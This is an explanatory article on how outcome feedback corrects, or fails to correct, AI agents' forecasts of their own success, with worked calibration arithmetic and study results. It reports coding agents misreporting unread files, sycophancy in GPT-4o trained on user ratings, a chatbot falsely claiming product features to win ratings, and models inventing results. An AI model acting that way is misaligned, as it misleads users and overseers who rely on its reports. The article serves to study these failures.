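# Which errors outcome feedback can and cannot correct in deployed AI systems

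## What outcome feedback is and where a self-prediction can go wrong

People who deploy AI systems often need those systems to forecast their own performance. A company that uses a coding agent (a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands until it stops) to repair software would like to know beforehand which repairs will work. A help desk needs its chatbot to recognise the calls it should pass to a person. Such a forecast is a self-prediction, which is a system's statement about itself, such as its chance of success on a task or how often it will behave in a given way. Outcome feedback is information that comes after a prediction or action and shows what happened, but not why.

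For example, an engineer gives one such coding agent a bug report, and before changing any code, the agent states a 70% chance that its change will pass review. In review, the project's automated tests run on the change, and then a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the code, merges or rejects it. (Programmers call a change submitted for review a pull request.) Some days later, the agent's operator learns the result and can compare the 70% with a 1 if the change was merged or a 0 if it was rejected. After a year, the operator may have several thousand such pairs of predictions and outcomes.

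A bare verdict such as "rejected" doesn't show whether the fix was wrong, or too long, or whether someone else had already repaired the bug. Task feedback is information about how signs and results are related in the task, such as which signs matter and how much. For example, an engineer gives task feedback by telling the agent that maintainers merge documentation changes far more often than speed improvements. Psychologists made this distinction in experiments with people. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, had 133 students predict how many games baseball teams would win. Students who then received information about the task predicted better than students who received nothing, while information about their own habits of judgment alone gave no such gain. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration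 and Discrimination*, distinguish a further kind, performance feedback, which summarizes how accurate someone's judgments have been in general, for example that they were overconfident. An operator can compute that summary from a long enough record of verdicts.

The verdict has to come from outside the agent, because an agent's own account of how things went is another self-prediction. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents left some files unread in 67.9% of the runs that required them to review every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final message misled the user, either by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unread files.

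### Calibration and discrimination

Estimating probabilities well takes two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the changes it gives a 70% chance of passing do pass. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to cases that succeed than to cases that fail.

Suppose maintainers merge 40 out of 100 changes, so the base rate (the overall frequency of success) is 40%. Agent A predicts a 40% chance of success for every change. It is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help anyone decide which changes deserve a closer look. Agent B predicts 90% for half of the changes, of which 30 are merged, and 70% for the other half, of which 10 are merged. It is very overconfident, with an average forecast of 80%, but the changes it rates higher are merged more often.

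Researchers score self-predictions with three measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure; lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across groups of similar predictions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, and guessing scores 0.5.

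| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On the raw Brier score, which mixes the two skills, B scores worse than A. But an operator with the record of verdicts can read B's 90% as 60% and its 70% as 20%, and B then scores better. This is called recalibration, which means adjusting stated probabilities with a rule fitted to past predictions and results, while leaving the system itself unchanged. Recalibration doesn't help A, because A gives every case the same probability, which provides no way to tell the cases apart.

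People can also improve at one of these skills without improving at the other. When Stone and Opel trained volunteers to judge the period of artworks shown on slides, performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination. Teaching the features of each period improved discrimination but increased overconfidence on the easy slides.

### How far off coding agents are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both skills in a setting close to the running example. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, this agent could read the task and the code but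 not run anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, and in one variant it was also told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before starting | about 70% | 99% | about 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
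| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After finishing, looking for bugs | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |

The forecasters never learned any results, so these figures measure self-prediction before any outcome feedback. Tests alone decided success, so the gap cannot be due to a maintainer's absence or mood.

Discrimination between successes and failures was also poor. AUROC before the attempt was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. When the forecaster was given the finished change, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Oddly, the extra information did not improve discrimination and may have worsened it. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change raises the forecaster's confidence and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. The order of these scores is only suggestive, because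 with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes the margins are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's forecasts before the attempt).

In the middle rows of the table, Claude's forecasts fell steeply as the work went on and ended below its real success rate. Between the first and last checkpoints, they fell by 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and by 38 points on tasks it failed. The lower forecasts still did not separate good work from bad, so a model's modesty should not be taken as evidence that it can tell when it will fail.

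Asking agents to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review, but more than doubled the cost per task. GPT lowered its forecasts almost equally for successes (11 points) and failures (12 points). An operator with a record of past results could have improved calibration more, without the extra work, by recalibrating GPT's ordinary forecasts. That reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The other two models lowered their forecasts more for failures than for successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, 16 against 8 for Claude). This would mean that looking for bugs helped them tell failures from successes, although differences of that size could still be due to chance in a sample this small. In one case, a one-line fix that added a missing field to a library catalogue's search failed. The ordinary reviewing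 agent had given it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting agent read further, found that the code assembling the reply would drop the field anyway, and gave it 25%.

All three models are now old, and newer ones do not all err by the same amount or even in the same direction. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, overrated its chances by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another, and two small models overrated theirs by 22 to 41. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then grade their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded themselves about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself grades in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50. Claude Opus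 5 mostly graded itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. The study was preliminary, but it gives reason to doubt that a correction for one model will suit its successor, since subtracting 20 points from Opus 5's grades would have made them less accurate. Discrimination is also not always as weak as in the coding study. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested how well eight models judged their own progress in tasks with a physical or simulated body, and AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93.

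Models' forecasts of their own behaviour, the other kind of self-prediction, seem, if anything, worse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, for example by abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared the replies with measured rates. The average correlation across nine evaluations was 0.04. It was 0.16 when they asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general". The self-reports also understated harmful behaviour.

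### Control and view

To understand why the agent's 70% prediction is inaccurate, it helps to ask whether the agent can change each factor that affects the verdict, and whether it can observe that factor when it states the number.

| | In the agent's view | Outside the agent's view |
|---|---|---|
| Within the agent's control | How broad a change it plans to make | A fault it will write into its own code and fail to notice |
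| Outside the agent's control | The kind of task it has received | Whether any maintainer will look at the change |

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Unmerged changes tended to be larger than merged ones. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes and 55% of performance changes. In a hand-checked sample of 600 rejected requests, 17% had failed automated tests because of the agent's own changes, and 38% had closed without meaningful human attention. The 38% figure depends heavily on the sample and the categories used. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which looked only at bug fixes, attributes 17.3% of rejections to automatic closure after inactivity.

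An agent may be able to foresee a rejection that is not its fault. It cannot turn a performance task into a documentation task, but it can tell which one it has, and forecasts of 55% for the first and 84% for the second would be both calibrated and informative. An operator may reasonably set aside rejections that had nothing to do with the code when rating the agent's programming, but should keep them in when the goal is good forecasts of the verdict.

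Outcome feedback can teach an agent the average effect of a factor it cannot see, but not how that factor will turn out in a particular case. Suppose a maintainer reads two thirds of an agent's changes and merges 90% of those, but never reads the other third, which lapse. Overall, 60% are merged. If the agent can tell which changes will be read, it can predict 90% for those and 0% for the others, for a Brier score of 0.06. If it cannot tell, the best it can do is predict 60% every time, which scores 0.24. It can learn the 60% from outcome feedback, but more verdicts will not get its score below 0.24 unless it also gets more information about each change.

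An agent can also see a factor and still respond badly to it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, built tasks that no agent could properly complete, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. In one test GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks, but it stopped and gave the right reason without inventing a result in only 26. Some of these tasks hid the obstacle until the agent had begun work, so an agent making a forecast at the start can miss a factor that it could take into account halfway through. Operators can also bring factors into view by giving the agent more access. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists changes that failed because the agent lacked such access to private data or a separate code repository.

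### Sources of error

The simplest error is a wrong overall level, as when an agent states 80% confidence on average but 40% of its changes pass. The agent may also weigh its cues badly, where a cue is an observable sign imperfectly related to the result. For example, it might trust a clearly written bug report too much and ignore the kind of task. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) hints at how much information agents leave unused. One coding agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, while a small second model, after training, reached 0.77 from the agent's output alone.

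Other errors come from the record of outcomes. A verdict may arrive weeks late or never, or it may not reflect the quality of the agent's work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or a superseded change, and 33.1% showed no visible reason. Of the 364 merged requests they read, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's comments or repairs first. Even an accurate verdict can be attributed to the wrong decision. The agent may take two hundred steps, go wrong at the third, and receive one "rejected" at the end. Working out which earlier decisions were responsible for a later result is called the credit assignment problem.

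A self-prediction can also go wrong because of hidden causes, which affect the result but which the system doesn't observe, such as the maintainer who never looks. And a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If the agent gives a change a 30% chance of passing and the engineer therefore assigns the most careful reviewer, the change may pass because of the low forecast, which will then look too pessimistic in the record.

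Finally, chance can make a correct prediction look wrong. A change with a true 70% chance of being accepted is still rejected three times in ten, so one rejection is almost no evidence about whether 70% was right. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* makes the same point about people who learn from lotteries, where at odds of 60 to 40 a poor choice often wins and the win looks like a sign of good judgment. Chance matters less when the operator looks at more changes. Over ten independent changes that each have a true 70% chance, luck alone typically moves the observed success rate by about fourteen points, and over 100 changes by four or five.

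## Recording outcomes that arrive late, go missing or are scored wrongly

A longer record of forecasts and results reduces the effect of chance but does not correct faults in the record. If half the failures never reach the log, an operator will underestimate the failure rate as badly with ten thousand entries as with a hundred. The operator also has to decide early what to record, because nobody can reconstruct months later what information the agent had when it made a forecast.

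Each entry needs the forecast, the information the agent had at the time, the action that followed, the result, and the person or program that scored it. Two entries for the coding agent might look like this:

| | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 70%, 3 March, 10:12 | 85%, 5 March, 08:40 |
| What the agent could see | Bug report, full code | Bug report, code without the private test data |
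| Action | Submitted a 40-line fix | Submitted a 6-line fix |
| Result | Failed, 14 March | Not known yet, 20 March |
| Scorer | Engineer on call | None so far |

The date on the forecast matters because an agent can lower its forecast from 70% to 20% after seeing its tests fail. Without the date, the lower figure would look like a prediction made before the tests ran. Recording what the agent could see when it made the forecast helps prevent a similar mistake by analysts. For example, a correction that uses the number of reviewers' comments on each change may work very well on old entries, but it will be useless in practice because no comments exist when the agent makes its forecast.

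An outcome log needs a value for "not known yet" that is separate from success and failure. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, give an example from advertising. Their log lists the date of each click, the date of any purchase (or "unobserved" if none has been recorded), and the features of the advertisement and the user. An analyst also needs to know who scored each result, because a pull request that expired without anyone reading it counts as a rejection but is no evidence about the code.

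### Late results

Some changes turn out to be faulty after maintainers merge them, and an engineer has to undo them. The operator hears of these failures when they surface, but gets no report that a change is still working. A change with no recorded failure may be sound, or it may have a fault that has not shown yet. An operator who counts all such changes as successes will overrate the agent.

Advertisers have the same problem, except that the outcome that arrives late is the good one. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product three weeks later, so a click without a purchase may still lead to a sale. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, addressed this by fitting two models together. One estimates the probability that a click will ever lead to a purchase. The other estimates how long the purchase takes if it comes, assuming that delays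 are exponentially distributed. Under that assumption, a purchase that is still to come is as likely to arrive within the next day as it was on the first day.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) explains how to interpret a click that has not led to a purchase. Either too little time has passed or the purchase will never come, and a purchase model and a delay model together weigh these possibilities by the time since the click. The lack of a purchase is very weak evidence of a lost sale after one day but strong evidence after two months. Once both models are fitted, the advertiser keeps only the purchase model.

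The same arithmetic works for the coding agent. Suppose that 20% of its merged changes eventually fail, and that failures take 10 days on average to surface, with exponential delays. The share of changes that have visibly failed *t* days after merging is then

0.20 × (1 − e^(−t/10)).

Five days after each change, the log contains failures for 7.9% of changes (0.20 × 0.393). An operator who reads it then may conclude that 92% of changes succeed, when the true figure is 80%.

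| Days since merging | Share with a reported failure | Chance that a change with no reported failure will still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| 30 | 19.0% | 1.2% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. After five days, 12.1% of all changes are bad but still look fine and 80% are sound, so bad changes make up 13.2% of those that look fine.

A new model can also look better than an old one only because its changes are more recent. In these figures, 19% of last month's changes have failed, compared with 7.9% of this week's, so the agent seems to have improved greatly even though only the age of the entries differs. A fair comparison uses the same age for both, for example the percentage of each month's changes that failed within five days.

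An operator who knows the delays can correct the rate directly. By day five, 39.3% of the eventual failures have surfaced, so dividing 7.9% by 0.393 gives the true rate of 20%. But the delays are hard to estimate from recent changes. Failures that surface within five days take 2.3 days on average, so an operator who averages the delays seen so far would think that failures come quickly and that nearly all of them are already in. Early data also can't distinguish rare, quick failures from common, slow ones. If 40% of changes failed, with an average delay of 20 days, 3.8% would have recorded failures after two days, against 3.6% in the example. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to follow at least some changes for months.

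The exponential shape is assumed partly for convenience. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays between click and purchase often follow a periodic pattern, which differs from case to case. Their model learns the shape of the delays from the data, and it predicted purchases better than the exponential model on a real dataset. Failures in office software may well follow a weekly pattern too, since fewer people use it at weekends.

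Waiting for every result would remove the need to model the delays, but by then the record would describe an older system. In a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, which *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) uses as a benchmark, 58.7% of purchases and similar responses came on the first day and the rest arrived over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete results leaves a model badly out of date, but training it sooner biases it if every click without a recorded response is counted as a failure.

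Ktena and colleagues studied video advertisements at Twitter, where campaigns changed so fast that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage. They recorded each advertisement as a failure when it appeared and again as a success if someone clicked, then weighted the examples to offset the false failures. In live tests, their best methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than the same approach without a correction. Chapelle's correction did best with a simple model on public data, but every alternative that Ktena and colleagues proposed beat it with a deep neural network on Twitter's data.

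A company with a coding agent can wait longer for outcomes than an advertising exchange can. But if it changes models every few months, a 30-day wait takes up a substantial part of the time each model is in use.

The harm from delay also depends on how stable the task is. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied programs that choose repeatedly among options and learn from results as they arrive. They measured the harm by regret, the gap between the reward a program collected and what it would have collected by following the best fixed rule from the start.

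If results are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, delay only adds to regret. The program chooses each inferior option at most as many extra times as the largest number of results for that option that were outstanding at once. For example, an agent that submits ten changes a day and waits ten days for each result has about 100 results outstanding. Delay therefore makes it choose each inferior option at most about 100 extra times, which hardly matters over several years.

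In the adversarial setting, results may follow any pattern, including one designed to defeat the learner, and delay multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret. The method of Joulani and colleagues runs several copies of the learning program, so that each copy predicts again only after receiving the result of its last prediction. With 100 results outstanding, it needs about 100 copies, and each learns from only one result in a hundred. Regret limits often grow with the square root of the number of rounds, *n*, in which case the total is 100 × √(n/100), or ten times the limit without delay. Average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

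These are upper limits, and researchers have shown that the multiplied loss is unavoidable only where the learner finds out afterwards what every option would have earned. The smaller, additive limit also requires delays to be unrelated to outcomes. That condition fails when failures surface slowly and successes are never reported, so the operator still needs a model of the delays. Both methods also need each result to be labelled with the decision it belongs to, because the result of Thursday's change can arrive before the result of Monday's. Dividing credit for one late result among the many steps of a single task is a separate problem, known as credit assignment.

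### Missing results

Other results never arrive, because an earlier decision prevented them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial. The released defendants are not a random sample, since the judge chose them for seeming likely to return. Outcomes with this kind of gap are called selective labels, and an AI agent produces them whenever it declines a task or passes a decision to a person.

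In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes working as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a program could decide on applications better than its loan officers. When the program would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid. When the program would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment to look up. D'Amour could therefore check the program's decisions only on loans that officers had approved, but the company also needed to evaluate the extra loans the program would have made if it wanted to lend to more people.

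Outcomes for refused applicants can be estimated from approved applicants with similar files, but the estimates may be wrong. D'Amour warns that officers may have acted on impressions they never wrote down, in which case applicants with identical files could still differ in ways that affect repayment. The same problem arises when an engineer keeps certain bug reports away from the agent on a hunch about that part of the code.

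People tend not to notice the gap. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) reviews research on how people learn from outcomes, including Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 account of how people stay confident in judgments that have little or no validity. Part of the explanation is that people remember outcomes as counts rather than rates. Working out a rate also requires attention to the times when the event did not happen, which people often ignore. They also rarely look for evidence that might prove them wrong.

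Suppose an engineer chooses which bug reports to give the agent and believes they are good at spotting suitable ones, but their choices are no better than random. If the agent would fix 80% of all reports, it will fix about 80% of the ones the engineer picks. The engineer sees four successes for every failure and grows more confident. The agent would also have fixed about 80% of the reports held back, which would show that the engineer's choices added nothing, but nobody observes those outcomes. A computer log omits the same evidence if it records only the tasks the agent attempted, even if it records all of them accurately.

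The gap can also make a system too pessimistic. Suppose an agent drops any kind of task if its first two attempts fail. Among the kinds on which it would succeed 70% of the time, it will drop 9% (0.3 × 0.3) through bad luck. Its record for those will stay at zero successes out of two because it never tries them again. Its estimates for the other 91% will settle near 70%, so its average estimate across all of these kinds will be about 64%, even though every verdict in the log is correct.

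Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They use it to explain caution that people usually attribute to temperament or culture. The asymmetry comes from the learner's own choices, because it keeps choosing an option it overrates and discovers the mistake, but avoids an option it underrates and learns nothing more about it.

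Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who still choose an apparently worse option, but less often. An operator who halves the agent's database work after a bad week will therefore correct an unfairly low opinion of the agent more slowly than an unfairly high one.

The most direct remedy is to try some declined tasks at random. Suppose a kind of task that the agent has stopped accepting comes up 100 times a year, and the agent attempts one in twenty of them, making five attempts. If its true success rate is 70%, the chance that all five fail is about 0.2%, so the attempts will almost certainly reveal within the year that declining these tasks was a mistake. If the agent is bad at them, it wastes five attempts. The log should record the one-in-twenty probability with each result. An analyst can then count each attempt twenty times to estimate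 how the agent would do on all such tasks, including those it declined.

If a failure would harm someone, an operator cannot let the agent act on the tasks it declined, but may still be able to audit those tasks. The agent prepares its answer, a person handles the case as usual, and an expert judges the agent's answer afterwards. A help desk could do this with a random sample of the calls its chatbot passed on. It would get some evidence of which calls the chatbot could have handled, but not of how the callers would have reacted.

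Even without new attempts, the operator can calculate upper and lower limits for the agent's success rate across all tasks, including those it declined. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, attempts 700 and succeeds on 420, or 60% of its attempts. Its success rate over all 1,000 would be 42% if it would have failed every declined task and 72% if it would have succeeded on every one. The operator can't narrow that range from the existing log without making an assumption about the declined tasks. If the operator instead picks 50 of the 300 declined tasks at random, has the agent attempt them, and sees 15 succeed, the estimate for all 1,000 becomes 51%, with a margin of about 3.5 points either way.

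D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that tightens such limits when two groups of people make decisions under different rules. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to strict or lenient officers and wants to judge a program that has never made a live decision. The two groups of officers approve different selections of borrowers, so they reveal different outcomes. Among the applicants the program would approve, the analyst calculates the share known to have repaid under each group and keeps the larger figure, then does the same for defaults. No borrower can both repay and default on the same loan, so the analyst can add the two shares without counting anyone twice. This leaves fewer unknown cases than using either group alone. The method assumes that a borrower's behaviour depends on whether the loan was granted and not on who granted it.

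### Wrong scores

A result can also arrive promptly for every case and still be wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks. Automated tests pass all of its good changes, but also a quarter of the bad ones, because the tests never run the part of the program that broke. Out of 100 changes, the tests pass the 60 good ones and 10 of the 40 bad ones, so the log records 70 successes. An agent perfectly calibrated to this log will state a 70% chance of success on average. The operator will compute an expected calibration error of zero from the log, and further results of the same kind will only make the 70% figure seem better supported.

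The distortion is largest on the hardest tasks. A task with a true 90% chance of success passes the tests 92.5% of the time, while one with a true 20% chance passes 40% of the time. An operator who uses the forecasts to decide when a person should take over will be misled most on the tasks that most need a person.

If the operator knows how often the tests err, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

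true rate = (recorded rate − share of bad work passed) / (share of good work passed − share of bad work passed).

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.60. To learn the two error rates, the operator needs experts to recheck a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures. Here they would find about 29 bad changes among 200 that had passed. The error rates may vary with the kind of work. Tests that catch most crashes can miss most security faults, so applying the same correction to all work could raise some forecasts that should be lowered.

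The overall success rate in a log can look plausible even when the scoring is unreliable. Suppose the tests pass only 80% of good changes and also pass 30% of bad ones. If 60 of 100 changes are good, the tests pass 48 good changes and 12 bad ones, so the logged success rate is also 60%. Yet 24 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, and a task with a true success rate of 90% would have a logged rate of about 75%. Human verdicts have similar flaws, since maintainers merge some changes only after a reviewer has helped to repair them.

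All of this treats the scorer's error rates as fixed. But when a company trains a system on the scores, the system can learn to produce the kind of bad work that the scorer passes, so error rates an auditor measured before the training may no longer hold.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, saw the problem over the weekend and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy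 in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. If users tend to approve of flattery, a trial that measures approval will not expose it, however many users take part. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

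The account is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, so this case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of asking for ratings too early. They built a shopping chatbot that could see a table of product features hidden from the customer. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. They trained another on ratings given after the customer had made a decision and learned whether the product met the need. In training, a larger language model simulated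 the customers and what happened to them.

The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product did what they needed. The researchers also scored each decision: −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable one.

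| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An operator who saw only the first row would have judged the two chatbots about equally good. On average, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how good their decisions were, while those of the other chatbot's customers did.

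Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the customer knows when giving each rating. Straight after the conversation, the customer has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot's claims shape that guess, so falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution raises the rating. Once the customer knows the outcome, the false claim no longer does so. The researchers argue that even an inaccurate simulation of outcomes removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

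The experiment used small models that are now old, and shopping tasks in which one fact determined whether a purchase was good. Participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so if a chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase, that person would have had no reason to lower its rating.

In software work, an operator can make a similar comparison with real consequences by scoring each change when a maintainer merges it and again 30 days later, and keeping both scores in the log. With the delays in the earlier example, 95% of the failures that ever surface would have done so by the second scoring.

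## Measuring how much of the error feedback could remove

An operator with a sound record can work out how much of the agent's error is worth trying to remove. Part of the error comes from stating the wrong probability, and feedback can reduce that part. The rest comes from tasks that look identical to the agent but turn out differently, and it would remain even if every stated probability were right.

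Suppose the agent states a probability *s* for a task, and a fraction *q* of all tasks that look the same to it succeed. If the task succeeds, the squared error is (1 − s)². If it fails, the squared error is s². The expected squared error is therefore

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the stated probability and the true frequency. The agent can bring it to zero by stating *q*. The second term is the variance of the result given what the agent sees. It does not contain *s*, so the forecast does not affect it. Its maximum is 0.25, when half of such tasks succeed, and it is zero when the agent's information determines the result.

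### A worked example

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are type A, of which 80% succeed, and half are type B, of which 40% succeed. The agent can tell which type each task is, but it always states a 90% chance of success. Its expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 on type A and 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 on type B, which average to a Brier score of 0.33. Feedback could remove 0.13 of this, the average of the first terms, but not the remaining 0.20.

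The agent could remove the 0.13 in two steps. Overall, 60% of its tasks succeed, and stating 60% every time would lower the score to 0.24. Stating 80% for type A and 40% for type B would then lower it to 0.20.

Now suppose that a server fault affects a random half of the tasks of each type, and that the agent can't detect it and the log doesn't record it. Type A tasks succeed 95% of the time without the fault and 65% with it. Type B tasks succeed 60% of the time without it and 20% with it. An agent that could see the fault would state these four probabilities and score about 0.169.

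| Forecast | Brier score | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.33 | Nothing |
| Always 60% | 0.24 | A count of successes and failures |
| 80% for A, 40% for B | 0.20 | Results logged with the type of task, or task feedback |
| 95%, 65%, 60% or 20% | 0.169 | A monitor that detects the fault, plus results logged with its readings |

Verdicts alone can reduce the error to 0.24, as can performance feedback that tells the agent it succeeds 60% of the time. To reduce it to 0.20, the operator needs each task's type recorded with its result. An engineer who already knows the success rates for the two task types could instead tell the agent those rates, without waiting for results. Recalibration alone can't reduce the error to 0.20 because the agent gives every task the same number.

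As with the unread changes in the first section, no number of verdicts can lower the score from 0.20 to 0.169 while the fault stays unseen. In the log, 80% of type A tasks succeed, but the log would look the same if there were no fault and every type A task had an 80% chance of success. This holds only if the fault affects each task independently. If it lasted for hours, failures would cluster, and the agent could use its most recent results as a cue.

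More results of the same kind also don't help when the record leaves out a whole class of tasks. Young (2026) proves this with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training cases come from one place, where each result is a fair coin flip, but the case to predict comes from a second place, where a hidden switch determines the result. No number of cases from the first place reveals the switch's setting, while a single case from the second does. An operator is in a similar position with tasks the agent always declines.

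### Splitting the score without knowing the true frequencies

In practice, nobody hands the operator the true frequencies. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that needs only the stated probabilities and the results:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate among the tasks given that probability. A lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and the base rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate.

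In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert makes the formula easier to read by comparing three sets of forecasts: the originals, a recalibrated set that replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency, and a set that always states the base rate. Reliability is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones, so it measures how much error recalibration would remove. Resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of the base rate.

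The overconfident agent from the first section predicted 90% for changes that maintainers merged 60% of the time and 70% for changes they merged 20% of the time. Its reliability is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, its resolution is 0.04 and its uncertainty is 0.24, which gives the Brier score of 0.17 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.37. Recalibration lowered that score by 0.17 by removing the reliability term.

For the agent that always states 90%, reliability is 0.09 and resolution is zero. Murphy's formula correctly gives the 0.09 that recalibration would save, but it cannot reveal the further 0.04 available from telling the types apart, because it takes no account of what the agent saw. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, add that missing piece. They split the expected score into four parts, which in this example are:

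- 0.09 from miscalibration
- 0.04 from "grouping", meaning information the agent has but its forecasts do not carry
- 0.031 from differences between tasks that the agent cannot see
- 0.169 from noise that remains even when the fault is visible

Similarly, psychologists who study human judgment use the lens model equation to separate how predictable a task is from how well a person uses its cues.

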